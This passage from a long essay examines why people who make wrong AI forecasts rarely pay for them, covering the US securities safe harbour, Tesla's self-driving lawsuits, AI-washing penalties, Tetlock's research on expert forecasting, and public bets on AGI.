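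| LEAP experts | AI assists in 18% of American working hours (median) | 2030 |
| LEAP panel | AGI (median) | 2050 |

The LEAP panel defined AGI in its survey as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. That is an easier standard than beating top experts at virtually everything, which the AI Futures Project thinks may well happen before 2028. So different definitions cannot explain why the two groups' forecasts are more than twenty years apart. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate and before AI solved a Millennium problem, and some members may have changed their minds since.

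## What the law does with a missed forecast

In US law, missing a predicted date is not an offence. Investors or customers who lost money by relying on a forecast have to show that the forecaster misled them when making it, and the forecast's later failure is very weak evidence of that. A statement about what a product can already do is riskier, because it was either true or false when it was made.

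### Next year's car and this year's hardware

At a press conference in October 2016, Elon Musk made both a forecast and a claim about the present. He expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and he said every car leaving the factory already had the hardware to drive itself anywhere (level 5). Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes both in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), an order in a lawsuit by Tesla buyers.

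The two claims were, in effect, that the car would drive itself the next year and that it already had the hardware to do so. Nobody could check the first in 2016. Engineers could inspect the cameras and the computer, but nobody knew what hardware the car would need because nobody had yet written software that could drive a car anywhere. So although Musk's second claim was about the present, whether he was right depended partly on a guess about the future.

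Judges often have to sort out statements that mix forecasts with claims about the present. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered Musk's 2017 goal of building 5,000 cars a week. The court treated the goal as a forecast even though it rested on assumptions about present facts, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*. Factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the court did not accept this alone as proof that he meant to deceive anyone.

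Other companies have had less success presenting facts as forecasts. In a 2001 review, the law firm Paul, Weiss counted fourteen cases in fifteen months in which judges refused to protect a statement because it was about the present or the past. In one, a company had claimed that a takeover had already created new sales opportunities.

### The 1995 safe harbour

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a "safe harbour" that protects companies and their executives from many investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements. Under Title 15, § 78u–5 of the U.S. Code, these statements include revenue projections, management's plans for the company's products, and the assumptions behind either.

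A defendant can qualify in two main ways. One is to label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make the result different. The other needs no warning at all. The investors must prove that the speaker had "actual knowledge" that the statement was false or misleading, and if they fail, they lose. (Statements too unimportant to affect an investor's decision also qualify.) Since a defendant needs only one of these, the combinations work out as follows:

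| | Speaker did not know the forecast was false | Speaker knew it was false |
|---|---|---|
| With a meaningful warning | Protected | Protected, if judges follow Congress's explanation |
| Without a warning | Protected | Not protected |

The top right-hand cell is surprising, but the lawmakers who settled the final text seem to have intended it. In a report quoted by Paul, Weiss, they told courts to examine only the warning and not "the state of mind of the person making the statement". Some judges have resisted this, holding that a warning is not meaningful if it says something might happen when the company knows it already has.

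The "actual knowledge" test is hard to meet. An executive who picks a date without asking the engineers may be reckless, but does not know that the date is wrong. If the engineers give the date a 10% chance and the executive announces it as a certainty, the executive still does not know that the product will be late, although investors could argue that calling the date certain was misleading. They would need evidence of what the executive had heard and believed, such as an email from the engineers. But another part of the 1995 Act usually prevents them from demanding the company's documents until a judge has decided whether to dismiss their case.

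Executives on a conference call can give the warning by saying that results may differ and pointing listeners to a written list of risks, which is why many such calls open with a standard disclaimer. The section does not require anyone to update a forecast, even one its author no longer believes.

The safe harbour has limits. It applies only to lawsuits by private parties under this part of securities law, so regulators and customers can still take action. It covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, when outsiders know least about the company. Anthropic could not have relied on it for the forecasts in its 2023 presentation to private investors. SpaceX could not have relied on it for forecasts connected with its 2026 initial public offering, though Musk's revenue projections that August, after the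 offering, could qualify. Even without the safe harbour, neither company would automatically have been liable for a wrong forecast, because wrong forecasts are not necessarily misleading.

### Puffery and the investors' suit

Judges also reject lawsuits over "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. IBM's chief executive was probably safe in saying that she was "absolutely positive" about Watson's impact on health care. A promise that Watson would cut cancer deaths by a tenth in five years would have been much harder to dismiss as puffery. The law therefore gives companies a reason to leave dates and tests out of their forecasts, which also makes the forecasts harder to grade.

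Tesla's investors ran into most of these obstacles. They accused the company and Musk of misleading them about its driving technology between 2019 and 2023. *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises* (Stempel, 2024) reports their claim that Musk had received about $39.4 billion from selling shares. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case in September 2024. *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that she found most of the statements to be protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when made.

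The appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025 without relying on the safe harbour. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges sorted the statements into three groups:

- **Safety.** The investors said that Musk had claimed the cars drove more safely than people. The judges read him as claiming only that a driver with the system was safer than one without it, since Tesla told owners to stay "fully attentive".
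- **Capability.** Musk had called the system "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges did not think this meant the cars were already fully autonomous, because he had also mentioned that he still had to intervene.
- **Timing.** At least four of the eight statements about dates were clearly opinions. An honest opinion can turn out wrong without having been false, and the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved his own dates.

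The investors also had to provide facts pointing strongly to fraud or "deliberate recklessness". The judges thought Tesla's repeated warnings about delays counted against both. Musk's share sales did not persuade them either, because he had sold after the bad news came out and needed cash to buy Twitter.

Tesla had told California's regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" when he spoke about timing. Extrapolation is a real forecasting method, although a poor one for driverless cars. The judges did not discuss whether a long run of missed dates makes it harder to believe honestly in the next one. Such a record seems relevant but would not be decisive, because some people stay sincerely optimistic for years.

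The decision does not bind other courts. In January 2026 the same judges refused to reconsider it (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). Another group of investors has brought a similar suit, and in April Tesla asked a judge to dismiss it too, calling the allegations "nearly identical" (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

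Musk did lose a securities case in March 2026, when a jury found him liable for false or misleading statements about how many fake accounts Twitter had (Randall, 2026, *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*). Those statements concerned a present fact, though one that is hard to measure, rather than a forecast.

### The buyers' suit and the October 2026 decision

Tesla's customers sued under California's consumer laws, to which the safe harbour does not apply. They have to show that the company's statements would mislead a reasonable consumer, which is easier than proving what Musk privately believed. Their representative, Thomas LoSavio, paid $8,000 in early 2017 for two packages of driving features. Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla replied that merely failing to achieve a "long-term aspirational goal" could not be fraud.

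In May 2024 Lin let the buyers continue with both of the 2016 claims, about the hardware and the drive across the country, according to Claims Journal (2024). The court had thrown out an earlier version of their complaint but allowed them to rewrite it. Even the forecast could therefore support a lawsuit under consumer law, at least at this early stage. Lin wrote that if Tesla meant its hardware was good enough for high or full automation, the complaint "plainly alleges sufficient falsity" (quoted in Transport Topics' *Judge*). She ruled only that the case could go on, not that the claim was false.

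The buyers then asked to sue as a class, so that one trial would settle thousands of claims. Lin agreed in August 2025, but only for the hardware claim. Tesla had displayed that claim on its website from October 2016 to August 2024, and Lin thought that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read the page. She dropped the cross-country forecast from the class case because too few buyers had seen it, not because it was about the future. Musk had made the forecast only four times, and one of his tweets about it drew about 300 reactions.

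Tesla pointed out that only about 14,000 of its website's more than 11 million visitors in December 2019, or roughly one in 800, visited its Autopilot page. Lin answered that most visitors had not come to buy the software, so the ratio showed little about those who had. Tesla also argued that some customers had taken the hardware claim as "mere puffery". She rejected this too, because the test is what a reasonable person would think important. The buyers could also cite Musk's admission on a later call that many older cars would need new computers. He said on the same call that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

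On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned Lin's order. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. The judges did not decide whether the hardware claim was true, and the lawsuit is still pending. The buyers have asked a larger panel of the court's judges to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

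If the decision stands, though, most buyers will probably never get a ruling on whether Tesla's claim was true. Few people would pay lawyers and expert witnesses for years to recover $8,000. A thousand buyers suing together could share those costs and seek $8 million. The argument against class actions is that they can force a company to pay people it never misled. The US Chamber of Commerce, which supported Tesla in court, warned of "overbroad and meritless" suits. But Tesla kept the claim on its website for nearly eight years and sold its cars directly to customers, so Lin reasonably assumed that most buyers had seen it.

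### California's regulator and the court in Seoul

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses Tesla to make and sell cars in the state, so it did not need to find a group of misled buyers. It objected to what the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" implied about the cars Tesla was selling, not to any of the dates Musk had forecast. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, the DMV said that the cars could not drive autonomously when the advertisements appeared and still could not.

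An administrative judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV agreed that Tesla had broken the law, according to its press release *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. But it permanently put off suspending the manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to fix its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla did so and kept both licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. The case lasted more than two years and only required Tesla to change its advertising.

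A Seoul court dismissed refund claims against Tesla on 29 October 2026, brought by 88 owners who had bought Full Self-Driving between 2019 and 2022. Colliander (2026) gives the court's reasons in *Domstol* ("Court"), an article on a Swedish business news site. The court found that the package had never included a promise of a car that needed no human involvement. It said that further features depended on technical progress and official approval, and that buyers should have known some could take a long time. It also found that Tesla had delivered part of the package, and did not blame the company for delays caused by regulations.

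The rulings in Seoul and California contradict each other less than they seem to, because the Korean judges had to decide what Tesla owed its customers under the contract, and the California department whether the names would mislead the public. A name can mislead people even if the contract promises much less. Still, a buyer who pays for something called Full Self-Driving might reasonably expect more than some of the features, and the Korean judges left that buyer to bear the risk of delay.

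### AI washing

Regulators have been much more willing to act against AI washing, which means falsely telling investors or customers that a product uses AI or has certain AI abilities. In the US, the main regulators are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

| Company and regulator | The claim | The facts, according to the regulator | Penalty |
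|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built the ability it described | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay, legal services (FTC, 2024) | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer | $193,000 |
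| Presto Automation, restaurant technology (SEC, 2025) | Its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People helped with the vast majority of orders | No fine |

All four companies got into trouble over what their products did at the time. DoNotPay had also boasted that it would replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. The FTC quoted this in its complaint, but the case was about the quality of the service people were already paying for. Presto avoided a fine partly because it had cooperated and was short of money.

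The FTC has occasionally taken action against promises about the future. In September 2024 it sued the operators of Ascend Ecom, who had told customers that online shops run with AI tools would soon earn them thousands of dollars a month. The FTC said customers lost at least $25 million. But the operators could have checked their promise against what earlier customers were earning, and there is no comparable record for checking a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027.

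These penalties were small, and so were most of the companies. Investigators can check a claim about present AI use against a company's software and staff records, so they can prove such a case without showing what an executive actually expected.

### More lawsuits in 2026

Private investors have begun to sue over AI more often. Randall summarises figures from Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, and Stanford Law School on the number of investor class actions in US courts.

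| | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related suits | 16 | 15 |

At that rate, the number would nearly double in a year. In the first half of 2026, AI-related suits made up 13% of the main group of filings but 73% of investor losses, or $385 billion of $529 billion. These losses are the drops in companies' market value at the end of the period each suit covers, when the bad news supposedly came out. They are not damages, and investors usually recover only a tiny part of such sums. A few huge companies also dominate the figures. Two of the 15 suits accounted for $1.235 trillion on a broader measure, which counts the fall from a share's highest price.

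The count combines complaints about forecasts with complaints about present facts, and a complaint is only an accusation. The rise may reflect more dishonesty, or more money in AI shares for investors to lose. Lawyers often file such suits soon after a share price drops, and the much larger fall in AI shares came in the autumn, after these figures end.

David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, said in an interview Reuters published on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. He named no companies. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* lists two kinds of fraud he said his lawyers were looking for, neither of which is a missed forecast: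 using AI to deceive people on social media, and failing to properly disclose a company's own use of AI.

The SEC could go further, because the 1995 safe harbour does not restrict it. In June 2024 its staff said they would consider whether companies had a "reasonable basis" for claims about AI's prospects. This was guidance, not a rule, but it suggests that a company should be able to show some evidence for a date it gives investors.

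### Should the law protect forecasts?

Congress created the safe harbour mainly because many members thought investors were filing too many frivolous lawsuits and because companies had avoided making forecasts for fear of being sued, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress (Securities Litigation Reform)* (1996). Managers usually know more about their companies than outsiders do, so investors lose useful information when managers keep quiet.

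Honest forecasts also fail regularly. Suppose a company gives investors ten forecasts, each with a 70% chance of coming true. It should expect to miss three. If every miss led to a lawsuit that cost $5 million to defend, the company would spend $15 million on lawyers, while a company that made no forecasts would spend nothing. Without some protection, careful managers would have good reason to say less, but reckless ones might carry on.

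The safe harbour did not clearly produce the better forecasts Congress wanted. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* reports that the SEC saw no improvement in the quality or amount of companies' forward-looking statements after the Act. One explanation was that judges had not yet made clear how the rule worked. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes both sharing projections and investors' lawsuits over failed ones as routine.

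Critics can also object that the protection hardly depends on how good a forecast is. A team that studied a problem for months and an executive who guesses during an interview can use the same paragraph of warnings. Neither has to give a probability, publish a record of past forecasts, or tell investors when a predicted date begins to look hopeless. An older, stricter SEC rule, from 1979, protects a projection in a company's official filings only if the company made it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. If that standard applied to everything executives say, a judge could ask what evidence supported a date. But the judge would be asking after the date had passed, when most evidence for it would look weak.

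Abolishing the safe harbour would probably change less than its critics hope. Tesla's investors lost their appeal on other grounds, because they could not show that Musk's statements were false or that he meant to deceive. A narrower reform would stop a warning from protecting someone who knows that a forecast is false. The "actual knowledge" test would still protect honest forecasters, but their cases might take longer and cost more, because the court would have to find out what an executive knew, which can take years, instead of just reading the warning.

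## Why forecasting errors have rarely cost their authors

The law's protection for honest forecasts helps explain why some investors lose their lawsuits, but not why Herbert Simon's career prospered after 1967 or why Google hired Ray Kurzweil, since nobody had sued either man over his predictions. Several other explanations are common, but each fits only some of the cases since 1954.

### Tetlock's study of expert forecasts

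Forecasters outside AI have rarely suffered for their errors either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing experts' political and economic forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In its opening chapter, "Quantifying the Unquantifiable", he writes that there is nothing odd about experts taking part in public debates, but "it is odd to keep score".

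About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists took part anonymously in Tetlock's study, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), a Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question had three possible answers, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the answers, so 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Tetlock then measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is good if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is good if the expert gives high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't.

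Gardner and Tetlock count some 28,000 predictions, but Colvin's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) gives 82,361. The figures roughly agree if Colvin counted all three probabilities for each question separately, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

The average expert did barely better than someone who gave every answer the same probability. Popular accounts of the study tend to leave out that experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But the experts did worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same. Colvin reports that the best experts could explain no more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while crude formulas explained 25% to 30% and the most sophisticated formulas 47%.

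Experts were also too sure of themselves. In an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. Their average Brier score on those events would be

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25,

which is exactly what they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Their overconfidence cancelled out everything they knew.

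Tetlock found that style of thinking helped separate better forecasters from worse ones. "Hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who combined many sources and often changed their minds. Colvin therefore overstates the finding on fame by writing that it was the only thing that consistently separated the two groups of forecasters, worse and better. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, describes that finding more carefully as a correlation between overconfidence and prominence in the media. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight".

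Tetlock's explanation is that television producers prefer an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia to one who thinks little will change. Fame could also make experts overconfident, and a correlation between fame and overconfidence can't show which causes the other, but in either case experts were still invited after being wrong.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock asked hard questions, and that experts would have looked better if he had included some easy ones. The participants also had nothing at stake, so we can't tell from the study how they would have forecast if mistakes had consequences for them. And expertise may help more in AI than in politics, since AI experts beat superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament.

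### Long horizons and loose wording

A forecaster with a distant deadline may have retired, changed jobs or died before it arrives. The officials who set Strategic Computing's goals in 1983 left DARPA eight years before the programme ended. Armstrong and Sotala often found horizons of 15 to 25 years, which would protect most people in the same way. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found no sign that anyone connected with even the best-known long-range forecasting studies had later checked the results.

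Some forecasters with short deadlines have also escaped consequences, so distance is probably not the main protection. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any person within about 20 months, and his company xAI raised $20 billion within days of the missed deadline. People also forget forecasts quickly. Gardner and Tetlock point out that by July 2011, *The Economist*'s predictions for that year had already missed the year's three biggest events, and that readers forget such predictions every year.

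Vague wording also protects forecasters. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure the accuracy of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, but concluded that it could learn little because so many were too imprecise to judge. Some were clear enough, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which was about 10 parts per million too high. But a 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a machine that only does well on IQ tests would count as "high-IQ".

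Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans who would be 14 or older in 2000, but the two sources researchers found gave different figures, and one of them counted only people 15 or older.

Forecasters often avoid blame for their errors because their wording is vague. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a paper by Tetlock and colleagues, points out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% chance to a 90% chance. If the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.01 on the first reading and 0.81 on the second, and the forecaster can choose the reading afterwards.

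Vague wording such as Minsky's "substantially solved" helps some forecasters, but others have done well without it. Simon's chess prediction had clearly failed by 1967, when no computer was world champion, and he still won his prizes.

### New dates for old ones

Marcus expects Musk to keep moving his date for superhuman AI as long as doing so raises his companies' share prices. The usual defence of a failed forecast, which Tetlock and his colleagues call "off on timing", is that the event will still happen, only later. A related defence is that the event almost happened. Many of the experts Tetlock studied used this defence themselves, but hardly any accepted it from people who had predicted something else.

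Not all of this is calculated. Many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to the actual outcome than they had written down, and people who think they were right see nothing to correct. Those who do notice a mistake change their minds too little. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory. If the theory is right, some event has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is wrong, 30%. The event doesn't happen. The expert's confidence in the theory should then fall to

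(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%.

Collins reports that after a surprise, foxes changed their confidence by about 59% as much as they should have, and hedgehogs by only 19%. In this example, the fox would still be 54% sure and the hedgehog 72%. A hedgehog who was certain that human-level AI was near could see the predicted date pass, sincerely feel almost as certain as before, and announce a new date.

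The timing defence is sometimes right, since a computer did eventually become the best chess player, but it doesn't always work. In 1967, R. Ross Macdonald said machine translation needed four to five more years, but American agencies had cheap human translators and did not restore funding. People who openly change a date can also attract more criticism than those who say nothing. *AI 2027* published revised dates and the reasons for them, and newspapers reported that it had postponed doomsday.

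### Reputations, and other people's losses

The committees that honoured Simon, Minsky and Hinton were judging their research, not the dates they predicted. The economist Robin Hanson generalises this explanation in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011). He argues that academics advance by showing they have mastered difficult methods, and that students, patrons and journalists like to associate with impressive people, so neither group cares much whether the forecasts come true.

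This explanation fits Simon very well, but good results did not protect Frank Rosenblatt, who lost his funding even though his line of research eventually led to today's AI. Kurzweil is also hard to explain this way. He was a successful inventor, but much of his fame comes from his forecasts, so their failure should have damaged it. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes Dan Luu's explanation that poor predictors keep an audience by picking out a few predictions that came true, or that sound as if they did, and using them to sell the next ones.

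Forecasters also suffer less from their errors when other people bear the losses. Medical students who avoided radiology after Hinton's warning, employees of the Lisp machine companies and people who paid for Full Self-Driving all had more to lose than the forecasters. Most had no practical way to make the forecasters compensate them. A doctor who chose a different specialty in 2017, for example, cannot prove what difference Hinton's speech made.

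This explanation fits company leaders less well, because they hold large stakes in their own companies. Anthropic bought less computing power than Dario Amodei's predicted dates might have justified, because he feared that being wrong by a single year could cost the company billions and bankrupt it.

### Why a bold forecast can be worth making

A bold forecast often pays off immediately, while the cost of missing it arrives years later, if at all. Suppose the forecast brings a benefit G today and will fail with probability m, t years from now. If it fails, there is a probability k that people notice and blame the forecaster, who then loses L. With a yearly discount rate of r, the forecast is worth making, for someone who cares only about personal gain, if

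G > m × k × L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

A forecaster might gain 10 now from a prediction that has an 80% chance of failing by its deadline in five years, with a possible loss of 50 if it fails. At a discount rate of 15% a year, the expected loss is about 20 if everyone notices the failure, so the forecast isn't worth making. If there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone notices and cares, the expected loss drops to about 5, which is less than the gain, so the forecast is worth making.

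The factors described earlier each lower this cost by changing one variable. A distant deadline increases t. Vague wording, replacement dates and forgetfulness reduce k. A strong research record or a rule such as the safe harbour reduces L. One of these can be enough to keep the cost low, which is probably why every explanation has exceptions, such as Musk, whose deadlines were not distant, and Simon, whose wording was not vague.

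A bold forecast can benefit its author greatly. DARPA's director obtained the first money for Strategic Computing within months of warning about Japan, and investors who accept an earlier date for AGI should pay more for a company's shares. But some bold forecasts brought their authors no obvious benefit. Minsky put his in a textbook, and Hinton was not raising money when he spoke about radiologists. People also make such predictions because they believe them.

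Organisations may have their own reasons to prefer overconfidence. According to Hanson, managers who promise too much often push their teams harder when they fall behind, and so deliver more. Project leaders avoid recording respected colleagues' doubts, because people usually look for someone to blame when a project fails. Gardner and Tetlock recount how Kenneth Arrow, a future Nobel laureate in economics, discovered during the Second World War that the US Army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He warned his superiors and learned that the commanding general already knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes."

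### How promises become requirements

Sociologists of technology have an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be careless or cynical. Harro van Lente set it out in *Promising Technology* (1993), a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and developed it with Arie Rip. It begins when researchers say that a technology could do something valuable. If funders and companies take the promise seriously, they put it on their agendas and set aside money and staff. The money comes with targets, so the researchers have to deliver what they had only described as possible. Rival laboratories and countries then start their own programmes for fear of falling behind, which makes the original promise look more credible.

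Van Lente and Rip's example was Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every couple of years. Chipmakers expected their competitors to keep this pace, so they planned to match it, and their plans helped make the forecast come true.

Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed this research in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). In their account, an expectation attracts money and coordinates people's work whether or not it is accurate. They also discuss the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that people who work directly on a technology often know its weaknesses and are less certain about it than managers and sponsors one step away, who depend on it but do not see the problems.

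The national programmes of the 1980s fit this account closely. Japan's planners described machines that could reason, Feigenbaum told Americans that they had to respond, and DARPA applied the idea to a planned robot scout that had to travel at 60 kilometres an hour. Robert Kahn, who was closer to the research, did not want his name on the timetable. Congress, DARPA and its contractors had all acted on the goals by the time the programmes missed them. They had little reason to blame the people who had first made the promise, because they would have had to explain why they had believed it.

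Moravec describes the same trap from the researchers' side, in his story of laboratories that could not promise DARPA less than they had before. But sponsors can get out of it, as the agencies that had funded machine translation for a decade did when they commissioned the ALPAC report and accepted its verdict. Van Lente's account is also hard to disprove, because a promise that comes true may have helped to cause its own success, while a failed one can be explained by saying the funders were caught up in a shared expectation. The account explains how responsibility gets spread out better than it predicts which promises will fail.

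### What the press reports

Marcus complains that technology journalists usually repeat Musk's predictions without mentioning how his earlier ones turned out. His example is a September 2026 article in *The Information*, an American technology publication, that repeated forecasts involving a billion humanoid robots without evaluating them. Consulting an expert might have helped, since when Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Brooks replied that no humanoid robot in use was even close to 1% as productive as a person.

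But journalists have reported Musk's record fairly often. Fortune (2024) noted that he calls himself "pathologically optimistic" and that he had shrugged off questions about Tesla's missed timelines. Axios' *A guide to AI's many dazzling futures* (2025) said he "is known to overpromise", like nearly every other AI chief executive. Marcus himself names two journalists who challenged company leaders in 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* and Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker*.

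Musk's missed dates were therefore public knowledge when investors gave xAI $20 billion. Some may have allowed for them, since an investor who expects everything Musk promises to arrive three years late can still decide that the company is worth buying. Most newspaper readers have even less reason to care, because believing a wrong date for AGI does them no harm. Hanson heard from a reporter that a large media company in Washington had dropped a project to collect pundits' prediction records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. The press may be leaving out forecasters' records partly because its customers don't ask for them.

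### Did the field pay instead?

The strongest objection to the claim that forecasting errors did little harm to those who made them is that AI researchers as a group did suffer for them, and learned from it. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that older researchers realised in the 1970s that they had expected progress far too soon, and that some later warned younger colleagues against claiming too much. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, remembered the AI laboratory growing explosively. A few years later, he said, "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." In 1976 Drew McDermott described AI as "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

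Some researchers had been cautious all along. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 did not seem especially optimistic, and typically expected human-level AI to take longer than respondents in later surveys did.

All this supports the objection for the field as a whole, but it makes each forecaster's incentive worse. Suppose one laboratory exaggerates and gains $2 million, and the disappointment later costs 20 laboratories, including that one, $10 million, shared equally. The laboratory loses $500,000 and is still $1.5 million ahead, while the other 19 lose $9.5 million between them. A researcher who expects colleagues to exaggerate can also expect to share the losses, so honesty offers little protection.

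A few individuals lost posts or standing after their predictions failed. Kyle Vogt resigned from Cruise and Ronald DePinho from MD Anderson, though an accident at Cruise and a financial crisis at MD Anderson played at least as large a part as any missed date. Leon Dostert's translation group lost its government funding. Hubert Dreyfus, a sceptic, endured years of jokes about losing to a chess program. It is hard to find anyone in AI who suffered lasting damage from a missed date without a failed product, an accident or lost money as well. But historians write mostly about famous people, so a young researcher whose career was ruined by a bad prediction in 1965 might have left no trace.

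### The risk of punishing forecasters

Heavier penalties could make forecasting worse. If people lose their jobs only for naming dates that are too early, they will name later dates or keep quiet. But forecasts can also be seriously wrong because they are too cautious. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. In every quiet year, someone who gave it no chance at all gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while someone who correctly said 2% gets 0.0004. On average, fifty years pass before the disaster strikes and reverses their ranking. An employer who fired whoever had the worse score each year would soon have only people who predicted that nothing would happen.

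Extreme forecasters can also be useful together. In *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), an interview on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen began by asking whether we want forecasters to be accurate or to form a kind of portfolio. Tetlock's data give some support to the portfolio idea. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes were in different directions. If one hedgehog says 95% and another says 15%, the average is a sensible 55%, and silencing either of them would leave a much worse estimate.

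These are good arguments against punishing people for a single miss, or for misses in only one direction, but not against keeping an accurate record, which would show too much caution as well as too little.

### Bets

Hanson favours bets because the two sides have to agree on what would settle the question, and the payment leaves a clear record of who was right. He wants governments to legalise such bets and people to be ashamed of refusing to bet on their public disagreements.

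So far there is little sign of the shame. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a wager in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, after he tweeted about AGI. Marcus got no reply to his million-dollar offers of 2024 and 2026, although he reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the 2024 offer to $10 million.

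Musk's silence does not prove that he disbelieves his forecasts, because a bet only puts pressure on people who would miss the money or mind looking evasive. A million dollars is the same share of a $500 billion fortune as 40 cents is of a household's $200,000. Winning would bring him almost nothing, while accepting would commit him to a written test and give Marcus a lot of publicity.

Bets work better between equals. In May 2025 two members of an online forum, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt, who expected one, would break even on average if its probability were

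5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 25,000) = 16.7%.

They defined a crash as any two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Remmelt later commented under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* on LessWrong that he had lowered his estimate of winning from a quarter to about one in eight. That changed his expected result from a $2,500 gain to a $1,250 loss, but he kept to the bet. Few of the people who made the famous forecasts have publicly said they were less sure while they still had something to lose.

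With a few weeks left, Remmelt has almost certainly lost, because all three companies were earning many times the amounts in the bet. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and many people would call a 25% drop in chip shares a crash. If the two men had bet on a "crash" without defining it, they would now be arguing about who had won.

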